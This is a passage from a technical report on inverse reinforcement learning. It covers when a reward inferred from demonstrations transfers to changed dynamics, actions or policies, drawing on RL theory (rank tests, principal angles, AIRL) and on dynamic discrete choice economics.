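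A matching pair of theorems covers changes of discount factor. The distance can again reach 1, this time because of potential shaping, even if the two discount factors are nearly equal. The only exceptions are environments in which the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, because it then never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

Changing the starting state does not make the ambiguity matter. As Skalse and Abate note, two rewards with the same optimal policies still share them whatever the starting state. This assumes that the source behaviour covers every state, which real recordings may not do.

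### How both sets of results can be true

The theorem about changed dynamics allows the reward to depend on the next state, while Rolland and colleagues use a table over states and actions. In the example with the unreliable doors, the learned reward transfers exactly if it is such a table. If the reward for "left" can also depend on the room the agent reaches, we can add 1 for reaching L and subtract 9 for reaching R. These changes average zero in the source, where "left" leads to L 90% of the time. In the target, where "left" leads to L 60% of the time, they average −3, and the agent avoids the left-hand door.

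Choosing the simpler table relies on an assumption about the true reward that can be wrong. For example, a penalty for collisions becomes a different table when the brakes change, so the policy can be wrong in the target environment even if the rank test passes.

The simpler table doesn't help when only the discount factor changes, because the source and target then never have the same shaping terms unless the actions make no difference. A second demonstrator with a different discount factor makes the positive result possible. The negative theorems don't rule this out because they concern only one source.

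The two groups also seek different guarantees. Rolland and colleagues check one target at a time, and the guarantee can hold for one target but not another. Engineers often can't specify the target that precisely. They may know only that the new car will handle much like the old one, so they would like the reward to work for every car of that kind.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, for demonstrators such as the soft-optimal one, exact transfer to every dynamics in an open neighbourhood of the source dynamics is possible if and only if the data identify the reward up to a constant. Such a neighbourhood contains all dynamics whose transition probabilities are within some small distance of the source's. The theorem also requires transfer under any limits on the agent's costs, including none.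 The proof finds two dynamics in the neighbourhood, however small it is, such that only rewards differing from the true one by a constant give the right policy in both. Data from a single source never identify the reward up to a constant when the reward is an unrestricted table over two or more states.

The theorem doesn't apply to the windy gridworld because its target environments don't fill a neighbourhood. They differ in how often the wind blows from each direction, but the agent has no influence over the wind in any of them. A full neighbourhood would include environments where moving left makes a north wind slightly more likely. A bonus for north winds, which no demonstrator could have revealed, would then affect the agent's choices. So an engineer relying on the rank test has to know which features of the dynamics will stay fixed, and even a slight change in those features is enough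 to lose the exact guarantee.

### Nearly exact transfer from one source

Even when the exact test passes, small errors can lead to the wrong reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one source environment, the next state is random whatever the action. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $\beta$, and actions otherwise have no effect. For any $\beta$ above zero, the two sources together identify the reward up to a constant. But if $\beta$ is tiny, the actions have such similar effects that the reversed reward, which penalises state 1, explains the demonstrators' behaviour almost as well as the true one. A learner with a finite number of recordings could easily infer the reversed reward.

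In the example's target environment, one action in state 1 keeps the agent there and the other sends it to state 0. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a soft-optimal agent stays in state 1 about 66% of the time under the true reward, but leaves about 64% of the time under the reversed reward.

The rank test can't detect this problem because it gives the same result for a tiny difference as for a large one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles, which measure how far apart the shaping terms of two environments are. A reward table with $n$ states and $k$ actions is a point in $nk$-dimensional space. Each environment's shaping terms form an $n$-dimensional subspace of it, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space.

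The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector in one subspace and a nonzero vector in the other. Each later angle comes from the same search, restricted to vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are $n$ angles. The first is always zero if episodes never end, because adding a constant to every reward counts as shaping in any environment. The last and largest, $\theta_{\max}$, measures how much the two subspaces can differ. If it is zero, they coincide and the one-source rank test passes.

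To find the angles, a computer calculates orthonormal bases for the column spaces of $M_1$ and $M_3$ and stores them as the columns of matrices $U_1$ and $U_3$. The singular values of $U_1^{\top}U_3$ are the cosines of the principal angles, and the smallest one gives $\theta_{\max}$. If the dynamics are only estimates, the error in the sine of each angle is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics, whereas even a small error can change the rank.

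Here are the angles for three versions of the two-room example:

| Chance of reaching L in the source ("left" / "right") | Chance of reaching L in the target ("left" / "right") | Largest principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 84° |
| 100% / 0% | 95% / 5% | 3° |
| 90% / 40% | 60% / 10% | 0° |

The probabilities change much more in the last row than in the second, but the larger change has no effect on which rewards the behaviour can distinguish.

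Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the transfer loss from a single source is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the learned reward in the source environment, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two reward tables that the learner considers possible. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and the entropy bonus.

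The proof has three steps. First, if the demonstrator is nearly optimal under the learned reward, then the learned and true rewards are close, apart from a shaping term in the source. Second, since the two rewards are at most $D$ apart, the part of that term that isn't shaping in the target has size at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$. Third, the loss of a soft-optimal agent grows at most with the square of the difference that remains after removing the target's own shaping terms. In the table above, doors that fail 5% of the time therefore give an angle term about 370 times smaller than swapped doors.

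This bound is compatible with the worst-case distance of 1 because of $D$. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so even a tiny mismatch in the dynamics can have a large effect when multiplied by a very large hidden term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards in advance and represent them as a table over states and actions, which removes redistribution. An engineer who can justify both assumptions can expect a reward learned in one environment to work in sufficiently similar ones.

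"Sufficiently similar" may be very demanding, however. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

$$\sin\theta_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;\lVert P-P'\rVert$$

where $\lVert P-P'\rVert$ is the most that the difference between the two transition matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. In a gridworld with 100 squares, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 45. The formula then gives no information once the difference exceeds about 0.022, and the engineer has to calculate the angle itself. Patience makes matters worse, as a discount factor of 0.99 raises the multiplier to 495. The constant $\sigma$ can also shrink exponentially as the agent looks further ahead, so the demonstrator must be extremely close to optimal under the learned reward before the first term in the bound becomes small.

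These are worst-case limits, and a large value doesn't mean that transfer will fail. They also require the demonstrator to take every action sometimes. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, its behaviour is consistent with rewards that differ by more than shaping, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to prove in that case without further assumptions about the reward.

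## Reusing a reward when actions are removed or added

Economists have long tried to predict how people will behave when their options change, such as when a government abolishes a welfare programme or farmers in rural India become able to buy insurance. Dynamic discrete choice is the branch of economics that studies this problem using records of repeated decisions. In its best-known early study, from 1987, John Rust inferred the costs that Harold Zurcher, the manager of a bus fleet, weighed when deciding whether to replace an engine.

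*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields use almost the same model. Economists assume that people always take the best action but care about some things the observer can't see. For example, Zurcher might have known something about an engine that wasn't in the records. If these private influences follow a particular distribution, the observed choices have the same probabilities as those of a soft-optimal demonstrator, so results from economics carry over to inverse reinforcement learning.

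Economists also found the same ambiguity. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't determine the reward, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 that they leave one free number per state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, take these free numbers to be the rewards of one reference action, labelled 0. In this report's notation, the rewards of any other action $a$ are then

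$$r_a=\lambda\log\pi_a+(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_0)^{-1}\big(r_0-\lambda\log\pi_0\big)$$

where $r_a$ and $\log\pi_a$ list the action's rewards and log-probabilities in every state, $P_a$ is its matrix of transition probabilities and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last two factors together give the demonstrator's value function $v$, so this is the earlier formula for the feasible set with $r_0$ in place of $v$ as the unknown. Economists often simply set $r_0$ to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out when that choice affects the prediction.

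### Removing an action

If an action is removed and nothing else changes, it doesn't matter which feasible reward is reused. Any two feasible rewards differ by a shaping term. Deleting the action's column from both reward tables doesn't change the potential that relates the remaining columns, so both tables still lead to the same policy.

Suppose a driver chooses between a local road, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the journey, and a motorway, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a junction. Exits A, B and C at the junction give rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a soft-optimal driver takes the motorway 76% of the time. At the junction, the driver takes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%.

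An observer who sees only these percentages can use their logarithms as rewards, which amounts to setting $v$ to zero everywhere. This reward failed in the two-room example when the doors changed places. But if exit A closes, it correctly predicts that the driver will take the motorway only 55% of the time and will then choose B over C 73% of the time. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove that the logarithms work for any restricted set of actions, even if the new agent makes more or fewer mistakes than the demonstrator did. The logarithms also give the correct change in value. Losing exit A lowers the driver's value by about 0.51 points, whether we calculate this from the true rewards or from the logarithms.

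The prediction depends on the demonstrator's discount factor. The logarithms fit the driver's behaviour whatever the discount factor is, but an observer who assumed 0.5 instead of 0.9 would predict that the driver takes the motorway 65% of the time after the closure. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, notes that researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance, often by copying it from related papers. However, one study of consumer goods estimated discount factors from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. Lau also shows that predictions needn't move in a single direction as the discount factor increases, so trying one low and one high value may miss the highest or lowest prediction.

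Removing an action can also remove states. In many models of firms, the state records the firm's last action, so removing an action also removes the state of having just taken it. Behaviour remains predictable in the standard version of this case because none of the remaining actions led to that state.

Predicting behaviour is harder when the remaining actions could lead to a removed state. Suppose an engineer deletes a car's reverse gear from a simulator, along with every state in which the car moves backwards. In the source environment, the car sometimes rolled backwards when the driver released the brake on a hill. The simulator must now send the car to a different state in those cases, which changes the dynamics. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that behaviour is then predictable only if the discounted probability of reaching each removed state is the same whichever remaining action the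 agent keeps taking.

Predictions can also go wrong when two actions are close substitutes. Suppose a commuter drives half the time, takes a red bus a quarter of the time, and takes a blue bus the other quarter. If the red buses stop running, the soft-optimal formula predicts that the commuter will drive two thirds of the time, although most people would replace the red bus with the blue one. The theorem about removed actions allows for other distributions of the private influences, including ones that make the two buses appealing on the same days, but the researcher has to know which distribution is right.

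### If the demonstrator never errs

Removing an action is much more of a problem if the demonstrator is strictly optimal. A driver who never makes mistakes always takes exit A, which doesn't show whether exit B or exit C is better. Once A closes, an agent with the learned reward may choose the worse exit every time. It may also be wrong about whether to take the motorway at all, since the remaining exits could be worth almost as much as A or far less than the local road.

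The theorem still applies to a demonstrator who errs very rarely, but the necessary data may be impossible to collect. At $\lambda=0.1$, the driver takes exit B about once in 22,000 visits to the junction and exit C about once in 485 million. Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action's probability stays above a positive minimum.

### Adding an action

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that behaviour after an action is added can be predicted only if the new action is, in effect, a mixture of old ones. In the simplest case, its reward is a weighted average of the old actions' rewards, plus or minus a known amount, and its transition probabilities are an average of the old actions' transition probabilities with the same weights. An example is the new option of following a navigation system that chooses between exits B and C by coin toss.

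This again follows from shaping, because an action whose transition probabilities are the average of the old actions' has a shaping term that is exactly the average of theirs. The feasible rewards therefore still differ only by shaping after the new action's column is added.

To predict how often the driver will take a new action, the engineer needs to know how its reward compares with that of an existing action, not just the reward itself. Suppose a new exit D opens at the original junction, with a known reward of 1.5. Using the true rewards for the other exits, we would predict that the driver takes D 29% of the time. Using the logarithms, which explain the earlier behaviour just as well, we would predict 82%, because every old exit has a negative reward in that table. If we instead know that D also ends the journey and that its reward is 0.5 higher than B's, both tables give 29%.

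Changes in dynamics are rarely predictable either. Two pairs of economists established the condition for predictability in 2014. The matrix $(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_0)^{-1}$ must be the same for every action, which is equivalent to the one-source rank test.

### A subsidy for new firms

Governments often change people's rewards without changing which actions are available to them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour after such a change is predictable if the change adds known amounts to the rewards. If it alters some rewards by a percentage, behaviour is generally not predictable, because the size of the change depends on the unknown reward.

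Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. Demand is high, medium or low, and the firm can't influence it. Data on scrap values and fixed costs are rare, so researchers commonly set one of them to zero. They tried both assumptions, and each produced a reward that explained the firm's behaviour perfectly but with a very different entry cost.

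| | True reward | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering at low demand, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | +5.5 | −0.3 | +89.8 |

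The two subsidies are the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But with the scrap value set to zero, the percentage subsidy appears to discourage entry and make the firm worse off. With the fixed cost set to zero, the percentage subsidy's benefit to the firm appears about 16 times too large.

Both assumptions are equivalent to potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero is the same as assigning a potential of 10 to the state of having been active in the previous period. The firm then loses 10 when it leaves and gains $0.95\times10=9.5$ when it enters, where 0.95 is the discount factor. This turns the entry cost of 9 into a payment of 0.5, and a 10% cut in that payment acts as a small tax. Setting the fixed cost to zero is equivalent to a potential of −110.

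The three versions do give the same prediction for one change in dynamics, in which all demand levels become equally likely in every period. Each predicts that the chance of entering at low demand rises to 87%. The predictions match because the researcher knows the profit before fixed costs at each level of demand, and the firm's actions don't affect demand.

### American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in real data on whether American landowners planted crops. The data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and 132 of them from 2008. Paul Scott had assumed in an earlier study that leaving a field without crops carries no switching cost, however long the field has been out of use. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this assumption by using the resale price of farmland to measure its value to the owner, which amounts to observing $v$, the function that choices leave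 undetermined. They rejected the assumption.

They then used each version of the reward to make two predictions. The first was the long-run elasticity of land use, which measures how much cropland eventually grows when crops become more profitable. Both versions gave 0.57, meaning that a 10% rise in returns increases cropland by roughly 6%. The assumption about switching costs makes no difference here because the data determine how strongly landowners respond to returns.

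The second prediction concerned a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so the researchers modelled the tax as an increase in replanting costs equal to 10% of the benefit of a fallow year. The model predicted that cropland would *increase* by 32% under the zero-cost assumption and decrease by 16% with the resale prices.

The estimated planting costs explain the difference. Under the zero-cost assumption, planting appeared to cost $722 an acre right after a crop but $2,584 after a fallow year. A fallow year therefore seemed harmful, so the supposed tax acted as a subsidy. With the resale prices, the estimated costs were $1,229 and $1,119 respectively, so a fallow year had a modest benefit.

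The second set of figures is more plausible but far from certain. The 95% confidence interval for the $1,119 estimate is $284 to $4,020, and the method assumes that sale prices reflect what land is worth to its owners. Even so, two rewards that fit the same planting decisions led to opposite conclusions about the tax.

### Predicting welfare

A policymaker may also want to know whether a change will make people better off, which economists call its effect on welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this effect can remain unknown even when behaviour is predictable. Suppose a change doubles every reward. The new behaviour is predictable, because doubling a shaping term gives another shaping term. But the old reward might have included a constant bonus in every period, which has no effect on choices. Doubling the rewards would double that bonus too, so the gain in welfare depends on the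 size of the bonus, which we can't infer from behaviour.

Adding known amounts to the rewards avoids this difficulty, as does removing an action while the states and dynamics stay the same. In both cases, the unknown shaping term shifts a person's value by the same amount before and after the change, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

### Bounds when no single answer is available

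Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make predictions without choosing an arbitrary reward. They consider every reward that fits the observed behaviour and satisfies some mild assumptions, and calculate the lowest and highest outcomes these rewards allow. They also show how to calculate the number of independent directions in which predicted behaviour can vary, which is the rank of a matrix that depends on the dynamics, the planned change and any equations the researcher imposes on the reward. If the rank is zero, all the rewards lead to the same predicted behaviour.

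They applied this to a similar simulated firm with two levels of demand and a 20% subsidy for entry costs. The subsidy actually reduces the share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry makes the firm more willing to leave. They first assumed that staying out of the market is worth nothing, that entry and fixed costs are not negative, and that profits before fixed costs are known. Under these assumptions, the share could fall by anywhere from 0 to 12.4 points.

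Next, they assumed that active firms earn more when demand is high, and that entry costs at least one period's profit but no more than the average lifetime profit of staying active. Under these assumptions, the fall had to be at least 3.4 points, so the effect must be negative. The gain in the firm's value had to be between 0.45 and 1.82, and the true gain was 0.95. The assumptions also ruled out a scrap value of zero, which researchers often use.

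Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also re-examined a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. They confirmed this ranking under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but only if the scrap value is the same in every state. If it can vary, subsidising the cost of starting to export could be the best policy.

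## Narrowing the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward

The easiest way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward has fewer free parameters, since this requires no new recordings. The most common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, so the table has one number per state instead of one for each action in each state. This rules out the reward that failed in the two-room example, because a table without action columns can't store a bonus for going "left".

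### Rewards that depend only on the state

If every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, that reward cancels when we compare two actions. The soft-optimal formula then gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,b)\big)\,v(s')$$

The value function $v$ is still the only unknown, but it is no longer arbitrary, because every choice gives a linear equation that $v$ must satisfy. Once the observer solves for $v$, the earlier formula for the feasible set gives the reward.

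Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant $v$ makes the right-hand side zero for every state and every pair of actions. Adding a non-constant function to $v$ would then change behaviour in at least one state.

The condition can fail when an action has random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the alternative always leads to C. The demonstrator's choice shows how C compares with the average of A and B, but not whether A or B is better. The reward remains ambiguous unless a choice elsewhere separates them. The condition also fails if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the wind in the windy gridworld.

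A third kind of failure comes from environments that alternate between two sets of states. For example, a delivery van might be at a depot on every even step and with a customer on every odd one. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 0.9 to the reward in every depot state and subtract 1 in every customer state without affecting behaviour, because the discounted loss on the next step cancels each gain. But if vans in the target environment can wait at the depot, an agent with the altered reward can keep collecting the bonus without the loss, and may never leave.

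Cao and colleagues give a test for such cases. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In a deterministic environment, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The van example fails the test because no depot is linked to a customer. The test also works with random outcomes if each state offers at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

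A state-only reward also cannot explain every policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, it has only $n$ unknowns but must satisfy $n(k-1)$ equations, so the equations usually have no exact solution for an arbitrary policy. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition on the environment determines whether two demonstrators with different discount factors would identify an *unrestricted* reward. An observer who correctly assumes a state-only reward therefore doesn't need a second demonstrator.

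### A fixed reward and a deadline

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) allow a separate reward for each action but assume that the reward table is the same at every step and that the demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps.

A deadline helps because only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so the demonstrator's choices on that step reveal how the rewards of the actions in each state differ. One step earlier, the choices also depend on the value of the final state. The observer already knows the differences in immediate reward and can therefore infer how the final states compare. The deadline also exposes potential shaping, because a bonus for entering a state on the last step is never cancelled by a later penalty for leaving it.

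Their condition uses a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can get from any node to any other. If the deadline is far enough away, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The delivery van example again fails the condition, since all the van's round trips take an even number of steps. A single action that leaves the agent where it is would make the graph aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise letting a mouse stay still in a maze if a neuroscientist wants to infer its preferences from its path.

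The graph is not enough if the dynamics are random. For example, if every state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does, a demonstrator behaves the same way whether one state gives 10 more reward than the others or all give the same reward. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics with sufficiently varied actions. They also allow the final state to have a value, but the observer has to know it, because a driver who cares where the car is when the recording stops would otherwise mislead the observer. The method also needs many separate recordings, because the observer must estimate the demonstrator's behaviour for each number of steps remaining.

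### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The conditions so far apply when the states fit in a small table and the dynamics are known. A simulated robot has continuous positions and speeds, and the learner usually doesn't know its dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced AIRL, a method for this setting that uses neural networks to learn the reward and the shaping term separately.

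AIRL trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the demonstrator. The other is a discriminator, which looks at a single step and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are neural networks and $\pi$ is the current policy. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and training the policy on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$. This reward simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

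When the policy matches the demonstrator, the optimal discriminator always outputs one half, which means that $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This $f$ would transfer poorly, since it consists of the same log-probabilities that failed as a reward when the doors were swapped. AIRL therefore discards $h$ after training and transfers only $g$.

To see why this can work, suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\lambda=1$,

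$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

so $g=r$ and $h=V$ fit perfectly. Any other solution must give the same sum. If the agent can reach two different states from $s$, then $h$ must differ from $V$ by the same amount in both. When links connect all the states, that amount is the same everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

A reward is "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. A state-only reward that AIRL recovers under these assumptions is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The paper also proves a converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must also be state-only.

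The proof needs a soft-optimal demonstrator, a state-only true reward, linked states and training that reaches the optimum. Cao and colleagues pointed out that linked states are not enough if outcomes are random. In an environment with only one action, chance can link all the states, but watching someone take that action reveals nothing about the reward. Their requirement that the actions be varied enough rules out this case.

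### The altered maze and the injured ant

The paper tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left. The researchers then moved the wall so that it had to go round on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tasks, the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner. The scores below are averages of the true reward over five runs in the altered environments.

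| What the agent used | Altered maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depending on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the source | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| An earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. With action-dependent rewards, the agent kept trying to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant's result was more mixed. The state-only reward was the only learned reward that got the ant moving forwards. The ant found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only about 40% of what it did with the true reward.

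The last row shows that the restriction isn't enough by itself. The earlier method evaluated whole trajectories instead of single steps and struggled to learn even the original tasks, so making its reward state-only didn't help.

### Why adversarial rewards may still fail

Several later studies found that AIRL transferred poorly. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, give two reasons why rewards from adversarial training are hard to reuse. One is the familiar problem that shaping depends on the source dynamics, and the other is that the reward depends on the policies the discriminator was trained on.

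Early in training, the discriminator has to distinguish an unskilled policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Later it has to distinguish a nearly perfect imitation from them, and a neural network trained on a new task tends to get worse at the old one. Reusing the finished reward means training a new policy from scratch. That policy starts out unskilled, so it may get misleading rewards for behaviour that the discriminator can no longer classify well. This can happen even if the dynamics haven't changed.

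Luo and colleagues deal with forgetting by combining discriminators from different stages of training into one reward. To make the reward less dependent on dynamics, they compress the state and the action separately and train the compressed versions to contain as little information as possible about the next state. The discriminator receives only these compressed versions, which should make a shaping term harder to learn. The reward can still depend on actions. In four simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics, the method achieved higher true reward than competing adversarial methods.

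The compression still restricts the reward, though less explicitly. Shaped and unshaped rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so any preference between them comes from the compression. The compression may also remove too much. For example, a car's present position predicts its next position well, but most driving rewards also depend on it.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also keeps rewards that depend on actions. It ties the potential in the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. This choice is one more assumption that we can't confirm from behaviour.

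*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) defends the original method, arguing that a state-only reward transfers if the matrix $P_\pi-I$ has rank $n-1$, where $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. Since engineers rarely know these probabilities, the paper models each row of $P_\pi$ as a probability distribution drawn uniformly at random. Random matrix theory then shows that, with many states, the rank condition almost certainly holds by a comfortable margin, with exactly one singular value of $P_\pi-I$ equal to zero and the others close to 1.

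They conclude that the failures come from unstable training, so they use different training algorithms in the two environments. In the source, they use proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from the current policy's experience and is more stable. In the target, they use soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and so needs less data. They report much better transfer with this combination.

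The theoretical part of this defence is weaker than it looks, because $P_\pi$ averages over the demonstrator's actions, whereas identification depends on the differences between actions. If two actions have identical effects everywhere, $P_\pi-I$ can easily have rank $n-1$, although the choice between them carries no information about the reward. The condition of Cao and colleagues would normally hold too if transition probabilities were drawn independently for each action, but in real environments they aren't. In a maze, for example, an agent can reach only the neighbouring squares. Unstable training may well explain some of the failures, but the rank condition doesn't rule out ambiguity as the cause of others.

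### Rewards learned from abstracted states

A state-only reward can also fail when it depends on details of the state that differ in the target environment. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) gives the example of ants with different pairs of disabled legs. The ants' legs move differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso is more likely to work for an ant with other legs disabled.

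Their method finds such common features automatically from demonstrations in at least two source environments. A single encoder, shared by all the sources, compresses each state into a few numbers, and a separate decoder for each source reconstructs the full state. This encourages the encoder to keep what the sources have in common and the decoders to model what is specific to each source. A discriminator compares the compressed states that the demonstrator and the learner visit, and the difference guides the training of a state-only reward. Gui and Doshi tested the method on simulated robots, including some that assist people, and found that rewards learned from two versions of a task could train successful policies in a third.

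However, their guarantee is limited. They call a reward transferable if the policy trained on it visits nearly the same distribution of compressed states in the target as the optimal policy. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If both policies' distributions are within $\varepsilon/2$ of each source demonstrator's, they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other by the triangle inequality.

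Checking the first half of this condition requires knowing how the optimal policy behaves in the target, which is what the engineer is trying to find out. The condition also excludes targets where good behaviour should look different. In the AIRL experiment, the healthy ant ran sideways and the injured one had to turn round before crawling, so even the torso moved differently.

### Weighted sums of known features

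An engineer can list the relevant features in advance instead of letting a network find them. The reward is then $r(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$, where $f(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ known features, such as journey time and distance to the next car, and only the $d$ weights $w$ are unknown. The features may depend on the action, so the reward need not depend on the state alone.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case. Let $F$ be the matrix with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each feature, and suppose no feature is a combination of the others. With two demonstrators in different environments, the reward can be recovered exactly if

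$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}M_1&M_2&0\\M_1&0&F\end{pmatrix}=2n+d$$

The unknowns are the $n$ values of each of the two demonstrators' value functions and the $d$ weights. The matrix has one column for each unknown, or $2n+d$ in total. If its rank is also $2n+d$, only one set of unknowns fits the behaviour. If some weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere, the rank can be at most $2n+d-1$, and a matrix with that rank identifies the reward up to a constant.

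They tested this on the investment model, where two demonstrators hadn't been enough to identify an unrestricted reward. The three features were the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. With 400 states, exact recovery requires a rank of $2\times400+3=803$. The matrix had this rank, and the algorithm recovered the reward, including the constant. The restriction works because the firm's behaviour could never have revealed a bonus for high productivity alone, and no weighted sum of the three features produces such a bonus.

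### When the restriction is wrong

The rank test shows that only one reward of the assumed form fits the behaviour, but not that the true reward has that form.

Suppose a driver can choose between two equally fast roads to the same destination. One passes a school and has three traffic lights, while the other has one light and no school. The driver doesn't mind traffic lights but loses 2 points by driving past a school, so at $\lambda=1$ the driver takes the road without the school 88% of the time. If the engineer's list of features includes traffic lights but not schools, a weight of −1 per light fits this figure exactly, and no other weight does. In another city, the road past the school has one light and the alternative has four, so an agent with the learned reward drives past the school, with a transfer loss of 2.

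State-only rewards carry the same risk when people care about how they reach a result. A passenger may dislike hard braking even if the car stops in the same place either way. A state-only reward can't express this, so the learner has to attribute the preference to the states that gentle braking leads to. The engineer could add the last action to the state, but the reward could then depend on how the agent got there, and much of the ambiguity would return.

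Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. The AIRL paper also compared state-only and action-dependent rewards on ordinary imitation tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the action-dependent version scored 1,840, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811. The difference was much smaller on the other three tasks.

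The choices the demonstrator faced determine whether the source behaviour reveals a mistaken restriction. In the school example, adding a third road with three lights and no school would reveal the mistake. The driver would take this road as often as the road with one light, which implies that lights have a weight of zero. But a weight of zero can't explain why the driver avoids the school.

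## Combining behaviour from several environments

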